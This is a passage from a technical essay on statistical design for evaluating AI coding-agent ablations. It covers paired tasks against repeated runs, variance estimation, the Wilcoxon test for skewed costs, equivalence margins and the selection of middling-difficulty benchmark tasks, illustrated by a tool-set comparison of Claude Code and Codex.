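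With T = 0.02 and V = 0.11, running 100 tasks three times each gives a variance of (0.02 + 0.22/3)/100 = 0.00093, and running 300 tasks once each gives (0.02 + 0.22)/300 = 0.00080. The last column repeats the calculation for a component whose effect varies more from task to task.

| Design with 300 runs per agent | Standard error, T = 0.02 | Detectable difference, T = 0.02 | Standard error, T = 0.06 |
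|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tasks, one run | 2.8 points | 7.9 points | 3.1 points |
| 150 tasks, two runs | 2.9 points | 8.2 points | 3.4 points |
| 100 tasks, three runs | 3.1 points | 8.6 points | 3.7 points |
| 30 tasks, ten runs | 3.7 points | 10.5 points | 5.2 points |

At T = 0.02, running 300 tasks once is slightly more precise than running 100 tasks three times, which is about as precise as running 257 tasks once. If the choice of tasks mattered as little as in Wang's comparison of two training checkpoints, T would be 0.006 and the two designs would be nearly equal. Both designs are much more precise than running 100 tasks once, which has a standard error of 4.9 points.

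Miller has an example in which the margin is larger. On 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, spending those 1,980 answers on 1,980 different questions would lower it to 4.2. (The example contains the variance error described earlier. Correcting it lowers each figure by less than a point.)

The formula includes T, which the table of required passes leaves out. With 500 tasks and nine runs of each, T = 0.02 raises the detectable difference from 2.0 points to 2.6. With 36 runs of each, the detectable difference is 2.0 points, double the 1 point in the table, and even with unlimited runs it would be 1.8. Detecting a 1-point gain on bugs in general would take at least 1,570 tasks, three times as many as Verified has, even with no run noise.

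### When repeats are the better purchase

A team that has already run all 500 Verified tasks once can get more data only by repeating them or moving to another benchmark. Repeating is well worth it at these values, since running each task three times lowers the standard error from 2.2 points to 1.4.

If the claim concerns only a fixed list of tasks, T drops out of the formula and only repeated runs reduce the uncertainty. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a method for comparing coding agents with few runs, selects a small set of tasks, compares a baseline with a new version on those tasks, and counts only the variation between runs. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a comparison on five tasks in which one configuration led by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because of a 0.300 lead on one task. With three runs of each task, the overall lead shrank to 0.0035 and the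 lead on that task disappeared. Jarmak limits the conclusion to those five tasks, as the design requires.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on a single task, which was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of the six averages. When two pairings were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart would have taken 39 to 113 runs of each. The repeated runs give precise estimates for this task only. When the researchers scored the same programs on flights from a later year, only a third of the improvement over the starting code remained.

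Repeats also pay when a new task costs money before anyone runs it. Say it costs c to prepare a task and r to run it once, so that a comparison of two agents costs c + 2Kr per task. Multiplying this by T + 2V/K and finding the minimum gives

K = √(V × c / (T × r)).

At T = 0.02 and V = 0.11, two runs per task give a smaller standard error than one for the same budget if preparing a task costs more than about a third as much as a run. Verified's tasks come ready to use, so the preparation cost c is close to zero. But a company might pay an engineer $100 to turn each of its own past bugs into a graded task. With $10,000 and runs at $3.26 each, it could afford 93 tasks run once by each agent, for a standard error of 5.1 points, or 75 tasks run five times by each, for 2.9 points. The formula's optimum of 13 runs allows 54 tasks and lowers the standard error to 2.6 points. Five runs are probably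 the better choice, because they achieve most of the reduction and the additional tasks cover more of the company's code.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) derived a formula of this kind for the score of a single model. They ran 16 models five times on 99 LeetCode programming problems and found repeats worthwhile only when a problem used at least as much of the budget as 3.5 answers. This threshold is higher than for a paired comparison because a single score includes the variation in difficulty between problems, which repeats can't reduce. Even unlimited repeats would have cut the variance of the median model's score by a factor of only 1.34. In a paired comparison, difficulty cancels, and the corresponding limit, (T + 2V)/T, is 12 in the example here. Advice against repeats that is based on single scores is therefore too strict for ablations.

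A few repeats can also measure the run noise. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) show in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* that the repeats need not cover every task. With 880 coding tasks and a budget of 1,100 answers, they run each task once and a random quarter of them a second time. If the two answers to a task nearly always agree, the score on this fixed list must be close to what further runs would give. On recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, their intervals for 15 of 16 model configurations were narrower on average than those from spreading the answers across tasks at random, with a median reduction of 31%.

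A team that repeats runs can concentrate them on tasks whose outcomes vary. In *AgentLens* (2026), five identical runs of one configuration gave the same result on 16 of 32 test scenarios and mixed results on the other 16. Based on figures from Bjarnason and colleagues, five attempts at each Verified task would give mixed results on about 37% of tasks for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym and 27% for Devstral-2 in nano-agent. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) applies Neyman allocation, treating each task as a stratum and giving noisier tasks more runs. Each task must still count equally in the final average. Noisy tasks are hard to find with only a few runs, since a task that an agent solves 80% of the time will give identical results in about half of all three-run pilots.

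### Estimating T and V from repeated runs

Wang separates data noise from prediction noise, which correspond to T and 2V in a paired comparison, and explains how to estimate both. The estimate of V for each agent is the variance of its K outcomes on each task, calculated with a divisor of K − 1 and averaged over tasks. The estimate of T is the variance across tasks of the difference between the two agents' average outcomes on each task, minus the remaining run noise of 2V/K.

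The subtraction matters when each task has few repeats. Two identical agents have a T of zero, but with three runs per task and V = 0.11, their average difference per task would have a variance of about 0.073 across tasks. Without the subtraction, a team would conclude that the choice of tasks matters a lot and that more repeats are pointless. Adding tasks doesn't fix the error, because every task contributes the same bias.

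Estimating run noise from the spread of the overall scores, as in the standard deviations of the ten-run study, is also wasteful, because most of the evidence is in how often the result on each task changes between runs. In Wang's example, with 100 tasks and five runs, an estimate from the five total scores has about 500 times the variance of one from the results on each task.

For teams without repeated runs, Wang offers a rule of thumb based on comparisons of many pairs of models. The paired variance T + 2V is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is now the overall score. For a score of 40%, the rule gives 0.24, the value used in the calculations above. The rule applies to models of similar ability with one run per task. Two versions of a steady agent can have a much lower paired variance.

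Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose that every evaluation report an *intraclass correlation*, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = (variance between tasks) / (variance between tasks + run noise).

An ICC near 1 means that the agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails each task. For several models run 64 times per question, the ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and FRAMES, which tests finding and combining documents. Reporting a measure of run noise, such as the ICC, is a good idea. A published ICC can help to plan a new comparison because multiplying 1 − ICC by p(1 − p) gives V.

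The paper also argues that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too, but the ICC can rise even when runs become noisier. In its results for GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o with web search had an accuracy of 6.6% and an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 with web search had 44.2% and 0.63. The paper interprets the higher ICC as greater consistency, but the run noise more than doubled, from about 0.04 to 0.09. The ICC rose because results varied more between questions for GPT-5, which solved some reliably and others not at all, than for GPT-4o, which failed nearly all of them. That variation matters little in a paired ablation, because pairing removes the difficulty that the two agents share.

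Mustahsan and colleagues also report that the ICC stabilizes only after 8 to 32 trials per question. Most of the change before then seems to come from leaving out the correction that Wang describes. For GPT-4o on GAIA's middle level, the estimate falls from 0.706 with two trials to 0.662 with 64. Leaving out the correction would by itself make the estimate fall from 0.710 to 0.662 over the same range. With the correction, two or three trials give a usable estimate if there are enough questions.

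Repeated runs of the same task should not all be treated as independent. Zhou and colleagues show the effect of counting five runs on each of 99 tasks as 495 separate observations. The resulting interval was about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new tasks, and about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about those 99. Averaging the runs of each task, then analysing one difference per task, gives the right interval for tasks in general.

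### Why a shared seed doesn't pair two agents

Giving both agents the same luck would cancel run noise, just as pairing cancels differences in task difficulty. Many programs accept a *seed*, a number that fixes the sequence of random numbers they draw, so one could try giving run 1 of each agent seed 1 and treating the two runs as a pair.

Using the same seed gives two agents the same random numbers, but those numbers can select different words. An agent with a search tool has a description of the tool in its instructions, so its model assigns different probabilities to the next token from the start than it would without the tool. Once the texts differ in length, the two-hundredth number might select a file name in one run and a comma in the other. The two agents' run noise is therefore practically independent, so its covariance is zero and the term 2V stays in the formula. Wang calls fixing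 the seed brittle because it works only with exactly the same model.

Simulation researchers cancel out luck when comparing two systems by using common random numbers, a method that *Scoring What Matters* (2026) traces back to the early 1990s. Each random number must play the same role in both systems. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) applies this to language models by changing the sampling step so that two models draw each token from a shared source of randomness. On benchmarks with Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, this method needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. It would probably help less with agents, because their runs soon contain different commands and files, so the two runs no longer have matching positions at which to share a random draw. The method also requires control over the sampling step, which commercial services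 don't usually offer.

A fixed seed has other drawbacks. It may have no effect, as in the study of flight delays, where the seed was a label the code never read. It doesn't remove the rounding differences that remain at temperature 0. Even if it made an agent fully repeatable, the result would describe only one arbitrary draw, and users will encounter others. Jarmak accepts attempts as pairs only if they share random conditions by design, and warns that choosing pairs after seeing the outcomes biases the comparison.

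Two agents' results can both depend on the state of the service that runs the model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that a hosted model's software, load and routing can change at any time without notice. If a team runs the baseline on Monday and the new version on Thursday, a change between those days looks like an effect of the component, and repeating the runs on the same two days won't reveal it. Running both versions on each task side by side, in random order, requires no extra runs and makes such a change affect both.

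## Three sets of tools on the same tasks, with three runs each

Yang and colleagues, whose 100 bug-fixing tasks extend Verified Mini to eight repositories, combined paired tasks with repeated runs to find out which tools a coding agent needs. When their study appeared in July 2026, there were three conflicting answers. SWE-agent's ablation had favoured special commands for editing and searching, mini-SWE-agent did well with little more than a shell, and companies such as Cloudflare reported large token savings when a model wrote short programs instead of calling tools one at a time. Yang and colleagues tested three versions of the same agent:

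- *default*, with all the agent's usual tools for reading, searching and editing files and running commands
- *shell only*, with a command shell and read-only tools for browsing files
- *code only*, with a single tool that runs Python or shell code in a session that stays open between calls

They did this with two agents, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex CLI running GPT-5.5. With each of the three sets of tools, each agent attempted the 100 bug fixes and 93 computation tasks, such as processing a data file, three times, for a total of 3,474 runs.

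### Keeping everything but the tools equal

The same Claude Code or Codex program runs all three versions, with a new configuration folder each time so that nothing carries over from earlier runs. For the bug fixes, the original repository sits in a read-only layer of the file system. The agent's changes go into a second layer, which the harness deletes before the next version starts. Git's reset command would not be enough because it leaves new files behind, and a leftover script could give the next version part of the answer.

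The harness also collapses the repository's history into a single commit, so the agent can't look up the real fix. It adds the grading tests only after the agent has stopped, and first undoes any changes the agent made to those test files. Then it checks that the test program can find the tests, because a program that finds none might report success.

Cost comparisons also need to control for prompt caching, in which providers charge less for text that their servers have recently processed. Every run of one version begins with the same instructions and tool descriptions, so providers may charge full price for them in the first run and a fraction of that in the next. Neither provider documents a way to turn caching off. Yang and colleagues therefore take the median amount of cached text in the first call of each version's runs, and count at least that much as cached in every run. The adjustment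 has little effect on their main results. With every token at full price, the two significant savings are 24.4% and 17.8%, compared with 24.6% and 19.9% after the adjustment.

The researchers had less control over Codex, which has no setting to disable its file-editing tool, so they could only tell the model not to use it. In an audit of the first set of runs, the model used the tool 344 times in the default version, 7 times in shell only and 4 times in code only. The model mostly complied, but the added instruction is another difference between the versions. The code-only version also removes the tools for reading, searching and editing and adds a session that remembers earlier steps, so the comparison measures the combined effect of these changes.

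### Memory and time limits

The machine can affect the result even when the software is identical. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) describes an experiment that varied only the computing resources for one Claude model and one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limits than with strict enforcement of each task's specified memory and processing power. Some of the failures under strict limits were crashes during brief peaks in memory use. Above about three times the specified resources, agents also began to succeed with methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages.

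The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 tasks with ten runs each. That is still about as large as the differences in pass rate that Yang and colleagues found between their tool sets, so running two versions on different machines could create or hide a difference of that size.

Time limits can matter more. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a longer limit closed a 20-point gap between harnesses with GPT-5.4 and shrank a 30-point gap with GPT-5.4 mini to 5 points. Under the standard limit, more than half of the failed attempts were timeouts. In August 2026 the maintainers of Terminal-Bench gave every task in version 4.0 the same limit of eight hours, which frontier models rarely reach.

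An equal time limit can therefore favor a fast version over a slow one, because it stops more of the slow version's runs before they succeed. Yang and colleagues stop any run that reaches 60 minutes and count it as a failure. This also caps the cost of the longest runs, so it could hide part of a cost difference. Counting the timeouts in each version is a simple check for both problems.

### One difference per task

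For each task, Yang and colleagues average the three runs of each version and subtract one average from the other. The analysis uses 93 or 100 differences, one per task.

Treating the 300 runs of each version as independent observations would repeat the mistake that Zhou and colleagues illustrated with five runs per problem. If a bug needs a long edit that is awkward to write as a Python script, the code-only version is at a disadvantage in all three runs. The design effect used earlier for repositories applies here too. With three runs per task it is 1 + 2r, where r is now the correlation between differences from the same task. If a task's three runs always gave the same result, r would be 1, and the variance would be three times what 300 independent runs would give. The error is usually smaller for pass rates. With the earlier values for run noise (V = 0.11) and for variation in the effect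 between tasks (T = 0.02), r is 0.02/0.24, or about 0.08, and treating the runs as independent makes the standard error only about 7% too small.

Token counts can show the problem more clearly. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compares agents on cleaner and messier versions of the same code, with ten runs per version on each of 27 tasks. The change in input tokens ranged from −47% on one task to +44% on another. The 540 runs give a fairly good estimate for each task, but they provide only 27 comparisons from which to generalize to other tasks. Agents used fewer tokens on the cleaner code in 16 of those comparisons and more in 11, and 27 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly 44% of the time.

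Biologists have long faced the same problem with repeated measurements of one animal. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found the error in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) avoids it in an agent ablation by averaging the paired differences within each task, then running a t-test with the number of tasks as the sample size.

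One of Yang and colleagues' arguments for pairing makes it look more useful than it is. They point out that, for Claude on the bug fixes, the standard deviation of cost across tasks is about ten times the standard error of the paired difference. But with 100 tasks, that standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by ten, so the ratio only means that the paired differences vary about as much as the costs. An unpaired comparison would have roughly twice the variance, so pairing halves the number of tasks needed, which is a useful saving but much smaller than the factor of ten suggests.

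### Ranks for heavy-tailed costs

A few runs account for much of agents' token use. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on every Verified task. Among a model's four runs on a task, the highest token count was on average about twice the lowest, but the ratio could reach 30. Models also used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved, probably because they rarely detect when they should stop. In one configuration in *When Agents Fail* (2026), the 5% of runs that used the most tokens accounted for about 83% of the total.

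A single runaway task can dominate an ordinary t-test, because it shifts the average and inflates the standard deviation. Yang and colleagues use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead. It ranks the paired differences by size, ignoring their signs and starting at 1 for the smallest, then adds up the ranks of the positive differences. If the tools made no difference, each rank would be equally likely to belong to a saving or an increase, so the p-value is the share of all possible sign combinations with a rank sum at least as extreme as the observed one.

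Suppose the code-only version saves 1 cent on one task, 2 cents on another, and so on up to 11 cents on an eleventh, but costs $1.50 more on a twelfth. In a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, the increase has rank 12 and the ranks of the savings add up to 66. Of the 4,096 possible sign combinations, 70 give the increases a rank sum of 12 or less and another 70 do so for the savings, so the p-value is 140/4,096, or 0.034. By this test the code-only version is significantly cheaper, even though it costs 84 cents more in total. A t-test on the average increase of 7 cents, with a standard error of 13 cents, gives a p-value of about 0.6.

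Both results are correct, but the Wilcoxon test is about whether a typical task gets cheaper, and a team paying the bill also needs the average. The same is true in health economics. According to the *Review of Statistical Methods for Analysing Healthcare Resources and Costs*, rank tests are the traditional method for such skewed data, but policymakers need the mean cost. An interval for the mean, from a t-test or from resampling tasks, belongs next to the rank test result, even if the interval is wide.

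### Cost changes in both directions

The table compares the code-only version with the cheaper of the other two, which was the shell-only version on the computation tasks and the default version on the bug fixes. The p-values come from the Wilcoxon test.

| Tasks | Agent | Pass rate (p) | Average cost (p) | Tasks on which code only was cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 points (0.74) | −24.6% (<0.0001) | 85 of 93 |
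| Computation | Codex | +2.5 points (0.10) | −6.7% (0.25) | 48 of 93 |
| Bug fixes | Claude Code | −1.7 points (0.47) | +14.4% (0.12) | 44 of 100 |
| Bug fixes | Codex | +0.3 points (0.70) | −19.9% (<0.0001) | 76 of 100 |

The two large savings are well established and would remain significant after any correction for four comparisons. The estimates are slightly conservative because the cheaper rival was chosen after the runs, and its low cost was probably partly luck.

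The 14.4% increase is harder to interpret because its p-value comes from a test that compares ranks, not averages. For the same runs, average input tokens rose by 26%, with a p-value of 0.75. A few very expensive tasks can produce a large average increase with a high p-value, and one task alone cost $2.33 more in the code-only version. The code-only version may therefore raise the total cost of Claude's bug fixes even though it has little effect on the cost of a typical one.

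Yang and colleagues trace part of the increase to editing. Without an editing tool, Claude had to write each change as a script, and its output tokens rose by 40%. Codex gained because it could put several lookups into one script and print only what it needed. Its tool calls fell from 22.9 to 17.1 per run, and the longest 1% of tool outputs shrank from about 40,000 characters to 17,000.

The effect on bug fixes clearly differs between the two agents. Code only was cheaper on 76 of 100 tasks with Codex and on 44 with Claude, a gap of 32 tasks with a standard error of at most 9. These counts are enough to show a difference, whereas a significant result for one agent and a non-significant result for the other would not be. Yang and colleagues attribute the contrast to agent design, but the two agents also run different models, and this experiment can't separate the effect of the model from that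 of the harness the way a crossed design could.

A small pilot had given more favorable results. According to the study's code repository, *onlycodes* by hyang0129, the pilot ran each version once on each of five tasks, and the code-only version cost 32% less than the default. The largest saving came from a task on which the default version had been denied a permission and kept retrying. Without that task, the saving is 24%.

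### Why cost is the more sensitive outcome

With Claude, 74 of the 100 bug fixes had the same outcome in all nine runs, so they add nothing to a difference in pass rates. But every task uses tokens, so the effect of a tool that saves a fifth of them can appear in all 100 tasks.

In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), repeated runs of one setting typically varied in cost by a factor of 1.34. The spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost, so it is natural to analyse percentage changes, or more exactly differences in the logarithm of cost. A factor of 1.34 is 0.29 on the logarithmic scale. The difference between two averages of three runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.29 × √(2/3), or 0.24, and over 100 tasks the standard error is roughly 2.4%. This design could detect a change of about 7% if the tool had the same effect on every task, or about 10% if the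 effect varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 25%. Swapping tools often changes cost by 20%, whereas few components raise the pass rate by even 5 points.

Failed runs complicate the comparison of costs. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens and the median completed run 81,510. That study calculates cost only over completed runs, so that a price always refers to finished work, but a version that completes only easy tasks can then look cheap. Yang and colleagues instead compare costs on the tasks that all three versions solved in at least two of three runs. On the 49 such bug fixes, Claude's cost increase falls from 14.4% to 4.1%, which suggests that most of the additional cost went into tasks that at least one version failed. Codex's saving remains significant on its 42 tasks, at 15.5%. These figures are a poor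 guide to a team's total bill, which also includes the failures.

### Did capability stay the same?

Yang and colleagues conclude that the tools change the steps an agent takes and the cost, but not the outcome. They cite the small, non-significant differences in pass rate and the high agreement between versions. When the majority of three runs decided each task's outcome, all versions had the same outcome on at least 91% of tasks for every combination of agent and task set.

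Much of that agreement comes from tasks that could hardly have shown a difference. All three versions solved 92 of the 93 computation tasks with Claude and 89 with Codex, which left almost no room for improvement. On the bug fixes, all three versions solved 49 tasks and failed 42 with Claude, and solved 42 and failed 49 with Codex. These are more failures than one would expect from the 76.1% score on Verified that Yang and colleagues cite for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. But only half of the tasks, those from Django and Sphinx, are certain to come from Verified. The other half come from SWE-bench more broadly and may include harder or flawed tasks that Verified leaves out. The harness may also contribute to the failures, because it builds its own Python environment for each task. Tasks with faulty environments would fail in every version and pull the measured difference towards zero.

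The agreement figures put an upper limit on the standard error of the pass-rate comparison. With Claude, 26 of the 100 bug fixes had mixed outcomes. On 17 of these, the majority result was the same in every version, so the pass rates of any two versions differ by at most a third. On the other 9, they differ by at most 1. The squared differences therefore total at most 17/9 + 9, or 10.9, and the standard error is at most √10.9/100, or 3.3 points. The reported p-value of 0.47 for a difference of 1.7 points suggests a smaller standard error, about 2.3 points.

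The minimum detectable difference is 2.80 times the standard error, or 6.5 to 9.2 points. If the code-only version's true solve rate on bug fixes were 5 points lower, the chance of a significant result would have been only 33% to 58%. Given the study's results, a large loss of capability is unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a smaller loss that many teams would care about.

### What an equivalence test requires

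Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend testing directly whether a difference is too small to matter. The team sets a margin m, such as 3 points, and then runs two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a loss of m or more and one to rule out a gain of m or more. If it can rule out both, the versions are equivalent within the margin. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the estimated difference, lies entirely between −m and m.

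For Claude on the bug fixes, that interval runs from about −5.5 to 2.1 points if the standard error is 2.3, and from −7.1 to 3.8 if it is 3.3. Either way, the data don't establish equivalence within 5 points. They would establish it within 8, but choosing that margin after seeing the result would defeat the purpose of having one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) takes its margins from the data, so it rightly describes them as limits on how large an effect could be and doesn't claim equivalence.

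Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives the formula for planning such a test. With V now standing for the variance of the per-task differences after averaging the runs, 80% power requires

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × V / m² = 8.56 × V / m²

tasks if the true difference is zero. An ordinary test uses 0.84 in place of 1.28. The larger number is needed because an unlucky result can cross the margin on either side, so each side can have only half of the permitted 20% of failures.

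Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses 0.84 for equivalence tests too, which gives a power of about 60% instead of the stated 80%. In Singh's example, two compressed versions of a model disagree on 17.7% of questions. For a margin of 2 points, Singh's formula requires 2,730 questions, while Lakens's requires about 3,780. The error doesn't affect Singh's larger point, which is that none of 16 published claims of equivalence between a compressed model and its original had stated a numerical margin in advance.

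The table applies Lakens's formula to Claude's bug fixes, with three runs per task and version.

| Margin | Tasks if the standard error over 100 tasks is 2.3 points | Tasks if it is 3.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 50 | 90 |
| ±5 points | 180 | 370 |
| ±3 points | 510 | 1,040 |
| ±2 points | 1,140 | 2,330 |

Even under the more favourable assumption, a margin of 3 points requires slightly more tasks than Verified has. Running two versions three times on each task would cost about $10,000 at the median price of $3.26 per run. If the true difference is not zero, even more tasks are needed, because less of the margin remains.

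Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for a margin can fall back on one that their budget can reach. The result then describes what the experiment could exclude rather than what difference would matter. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) set a margin of 10 points in advance for 40 paired tasks, although the records contain no practical reason for that number. The estimated difference was about −10 points, right at the margin, so the p-value for equivalence was close to 0.5 and the test was inconclusive.

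One way to set the margin for a choice of tools is to calculate how large a drop in the pass rate would cancel the savings. On a typical bug fix, Codex costs about 9 cents less with the code-only version. If each additional failure costs $20 of an engineer's time, a drop of half a point cancels that saving. If a failure only means another attempt for $1, it takes a drop of 9 points.

Only a loss matters for this decision, so one of the two tests is enough, and 0.84 is the right number for a single test. With the smaller variance assumed above, the test would need about 40 tasks for a margin of 9 points, which is fewer than the study ran, and more than 13,000 for a margin of half a point.

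## Choosing tasks of middling difficulty on eight agent benchmarks

In Yang and colleagues' comparison of tool sets, nearly three quarters of Claude's bug-fix runs went to tasks whose outcome never changed. Ndzomga proposes leaving such tasks out in advance by keeping only tasks that 30% to 70% of past agents solved.

Ndzomga tested the rule on results from eight agent benchmarks, which cover coding, scientific computing, web browsing, general assistance and customer service. The results come from 33 harnesses and over 70 model configurations. Most of the harnesses appear only on Terminal-Bench, and the other seven benchmarks have two each. On seven benchmarks, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, reducing the total from 1,006 to 373. The remaining tasks ranked the agents in nearly the same order. SWE-bench Verified Mini shrank from 50 tasks to 21.

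### Why middling tasks separate agents

A task that every agent solves adds the same amount to every score, and a task that every agent fails adds nothing, so neither can affect the ranking. Item response theory, which test designers use for school exams, extends this to tasks in between. In its simplest form, an agent with ability θ solves a task of difficulty b with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)).

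The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), so a small improvement Δ in ability raises the chance of success by about Δ × p(1 − p). The outcome of one run also has a variance of p(1 − p). Squaring the improvement and dividing by the variance gives the strength of the evidence from one run:

(Δ × p(1 − p))² / (p(1 − p)) = Δ² × p(1 − p).

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a task that the agent solves half the time, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and 0.09 at 10% or 90%, so one run on a 50% task is worth nearly three runs on a 10% task. The factor is still half its maximum at about 15% and 85%, but Ndzomga chose the narrower band to remove about half of the tasks.

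### Six ways to choose the same number of tasks

Ndzomga compared the rule with five others. All six chose tasks without using the results of the agents to be ranked. The stratified rule samples evenly across ten levels of difficulty. The greedy rule repeatedly adds the task that most improves the prediction of full scores. The table gives the average rank correlation between the subset and the full benchmark, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last column averages the results for individual benchmarks, leaving out SciCode.

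| Rule | Reported average | Average without SciCode |
|---|---|---|
| Middling (30–70%) | 0.910 | 0.936 |
| Easiest tasks | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Stratified by difficulty | 0.875 | 0.877 |
| Greedy | 0.842 | 0.857 |
| Random | 0.816 | 0.885 |
| Hardest tasks | 0.638 | not reported |

Ndzomga concludes that stratifying by difficulty works better than random sampling. But the average for random sampling seems to include its very poor result on SciCode, which has no stratified result. On the seven benchmarks with results for both, random sampling is slightly ahead.

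Choosing the easiest tasks works well because most of these benchmarks are hard, so their easiest tasks are often of middling difficulty. On Verified Mini, the rule that picks the easiest tasks and the rule that picks middling ones choose 95% of the same tasks. Most of the benefit comes from dropping tasks that nearly every agent fails.

With 20 randomly drawn tasks from Verified Mini, the correlation averaged 0.903 but ranged from 0.695 to 0.977 across draws. On the web-browsing benchmark Online Mind2Web, it ranged from 0.543 to 0.962. Ndzomga calls random selection unusable because of this variation. That seems too strong, because the lowest values are extremes from 100 draws in each of several tests, and the standard deviation on Verified Mini was only 0.026. Compared with the average random draw, choosing tasks of middling difficulty raised the correlation by 0.017 on Verified Mini and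 by more than 0.11 on Online Mind2Web, but did not raise it on Terminal-Bench.

Other studies also find that careful selection adds little. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) used a greedy search to choose 40 tasks from a teamwork benchmark. On models not used in the search, the subset's ranking agreed with the full ranking at a Kendall's tau (another measure of rank correlation) of 0.89. Random subsets balanced across the same eight skills reached 0.88.

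In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) estimated scores on ten agent benchmarks from a random fifth of the tasks, with an average error of 3.65 points. Their method lowers the error to 3.14 points by running a few cheap models on a pool of tasks and keeping the random draw that best matches the pool. They attribute the rare bad draws largely to a shift that all models share. For example, a draw with many easy tasks raises every score. Pairing cancels this shift, so a bad draw distorts an ablation less than it distorts a score.

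The middling rule fails on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming. Only 4 of its 65 tasks fall in the band, and a score out of four leaves most of the 24 agents tied. The rank correlation was 0.736, while random sets of four tasks gave correlations from −0.189 to 0.734. When fewer than a tenth of the tasks qualify, Ndzomga advises widening the band to 25–75%, then to 15–85%, and using the full benchmark if that doesn't help.

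### Why rankings survive a new harness better than scores

In one test, Ndzomga chose tasks using the agents from all harnesses but one, then ranked the agents from the harness left out. With the best rule for each benchmark, the average rank correlation was 0.92, only slightly below the 0.95 for leaving out one agent at a time. The accuracy of predicted full scores fell much more, from an R² of 0.90 to 0.65. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average score.)

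A ranking is less affected because it doesn't change if every score moves by the same amount. Suppose that, for past agents, the full score is about 20 points plus 0.6 times the subset score. Three agents in a new harness score 40%, 50% and 60% on the subset, so their predicted full scores are 44%, 50% and 56%. If the new harness is unusually good at the tasks left out of the subset, the true scores might be 54%, 60% and 66%. Every prediction is then 10 points too low and R² is −3.2, but the predicted ranking is correct.

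Ndzomga therefore recommends reporting rankings from a reduced benchmark instead of scores. The result means that the subset ranks agents in a new harness about as the full benchmark would. Models can still change order between harnesses if a harness suits one model much better than another, as in Zhao and colleagues' crossed study. That reversal can appear on both the subset and the full benchmark.

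### Middling for past agents, or for this one

A high rank correlation is weak evidence that a subset suits an ablation. With a new harness and the best rule for each benchmark, the subsets ranked about 90% of agent pairs correctly. Most of the misordered pairs probably had similar scores, as the versions in an ablation do. If the subset scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, two agents 10 points apart will be ranked correctly 99% of the time, but two agents 2 points apart only 68% of the time. Correlations on new runs would also be somewhat lower than those reported, because the reported subset and full scores come from the same runs and share the same random variation.

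A task's past pass rate also may not show how difficult the task is for the agent being tested. If half of past agents solved a task, the stronger half may always solve it and the weaker half never. Such a task works well for a leaderboard, but two versions of a strong agent will both solve it every time. An ablation needs tasks that the agent being tested might either solve or fail.

A benchmark may have few tasks of middling difficulty. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran an unchanged agent with the small model Gemma 4 E4B eight times on each of 128 bug-fixing tasks. It failed 83 of them every time, solved 10 every time, and had mixed outcomes on the other 35. In a separate experiment, five versions of the agent that differed in how the harness formatted the prompt ran four times each on 231 tasks. Of these, 135 were never solved and 13 were solved in every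 run, so the other 83 account for all the differences between versions.

In principle, a team could skip nearly two thirds of its runs, but it has to identify the uncertain tasks first. Piloting the baseline three times on each of 100 tasks takes 300 runs. Dropping 60 of those tasks saves 60 runs each time the team tests a configuration, so it takes five such tests to make up for the pilot. Public results require no extra runs, and those from a similar model and harness are the best guide to which tasks are uncertain.

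### Ten points on the subset, four on the benchmark

Suppose the team keeps 40 of 100 tasks, and the two versions would have the same outcome on each of the other 60. If the new version solves four more of the 40 tasks, it leads by 10 points on the subset. On the full set it also solves four more tasks, which is a lead of 4 points. In general,

full difference = 0.4 × difference on the kept tasks + 0.6 × difference on the dropped tasks,

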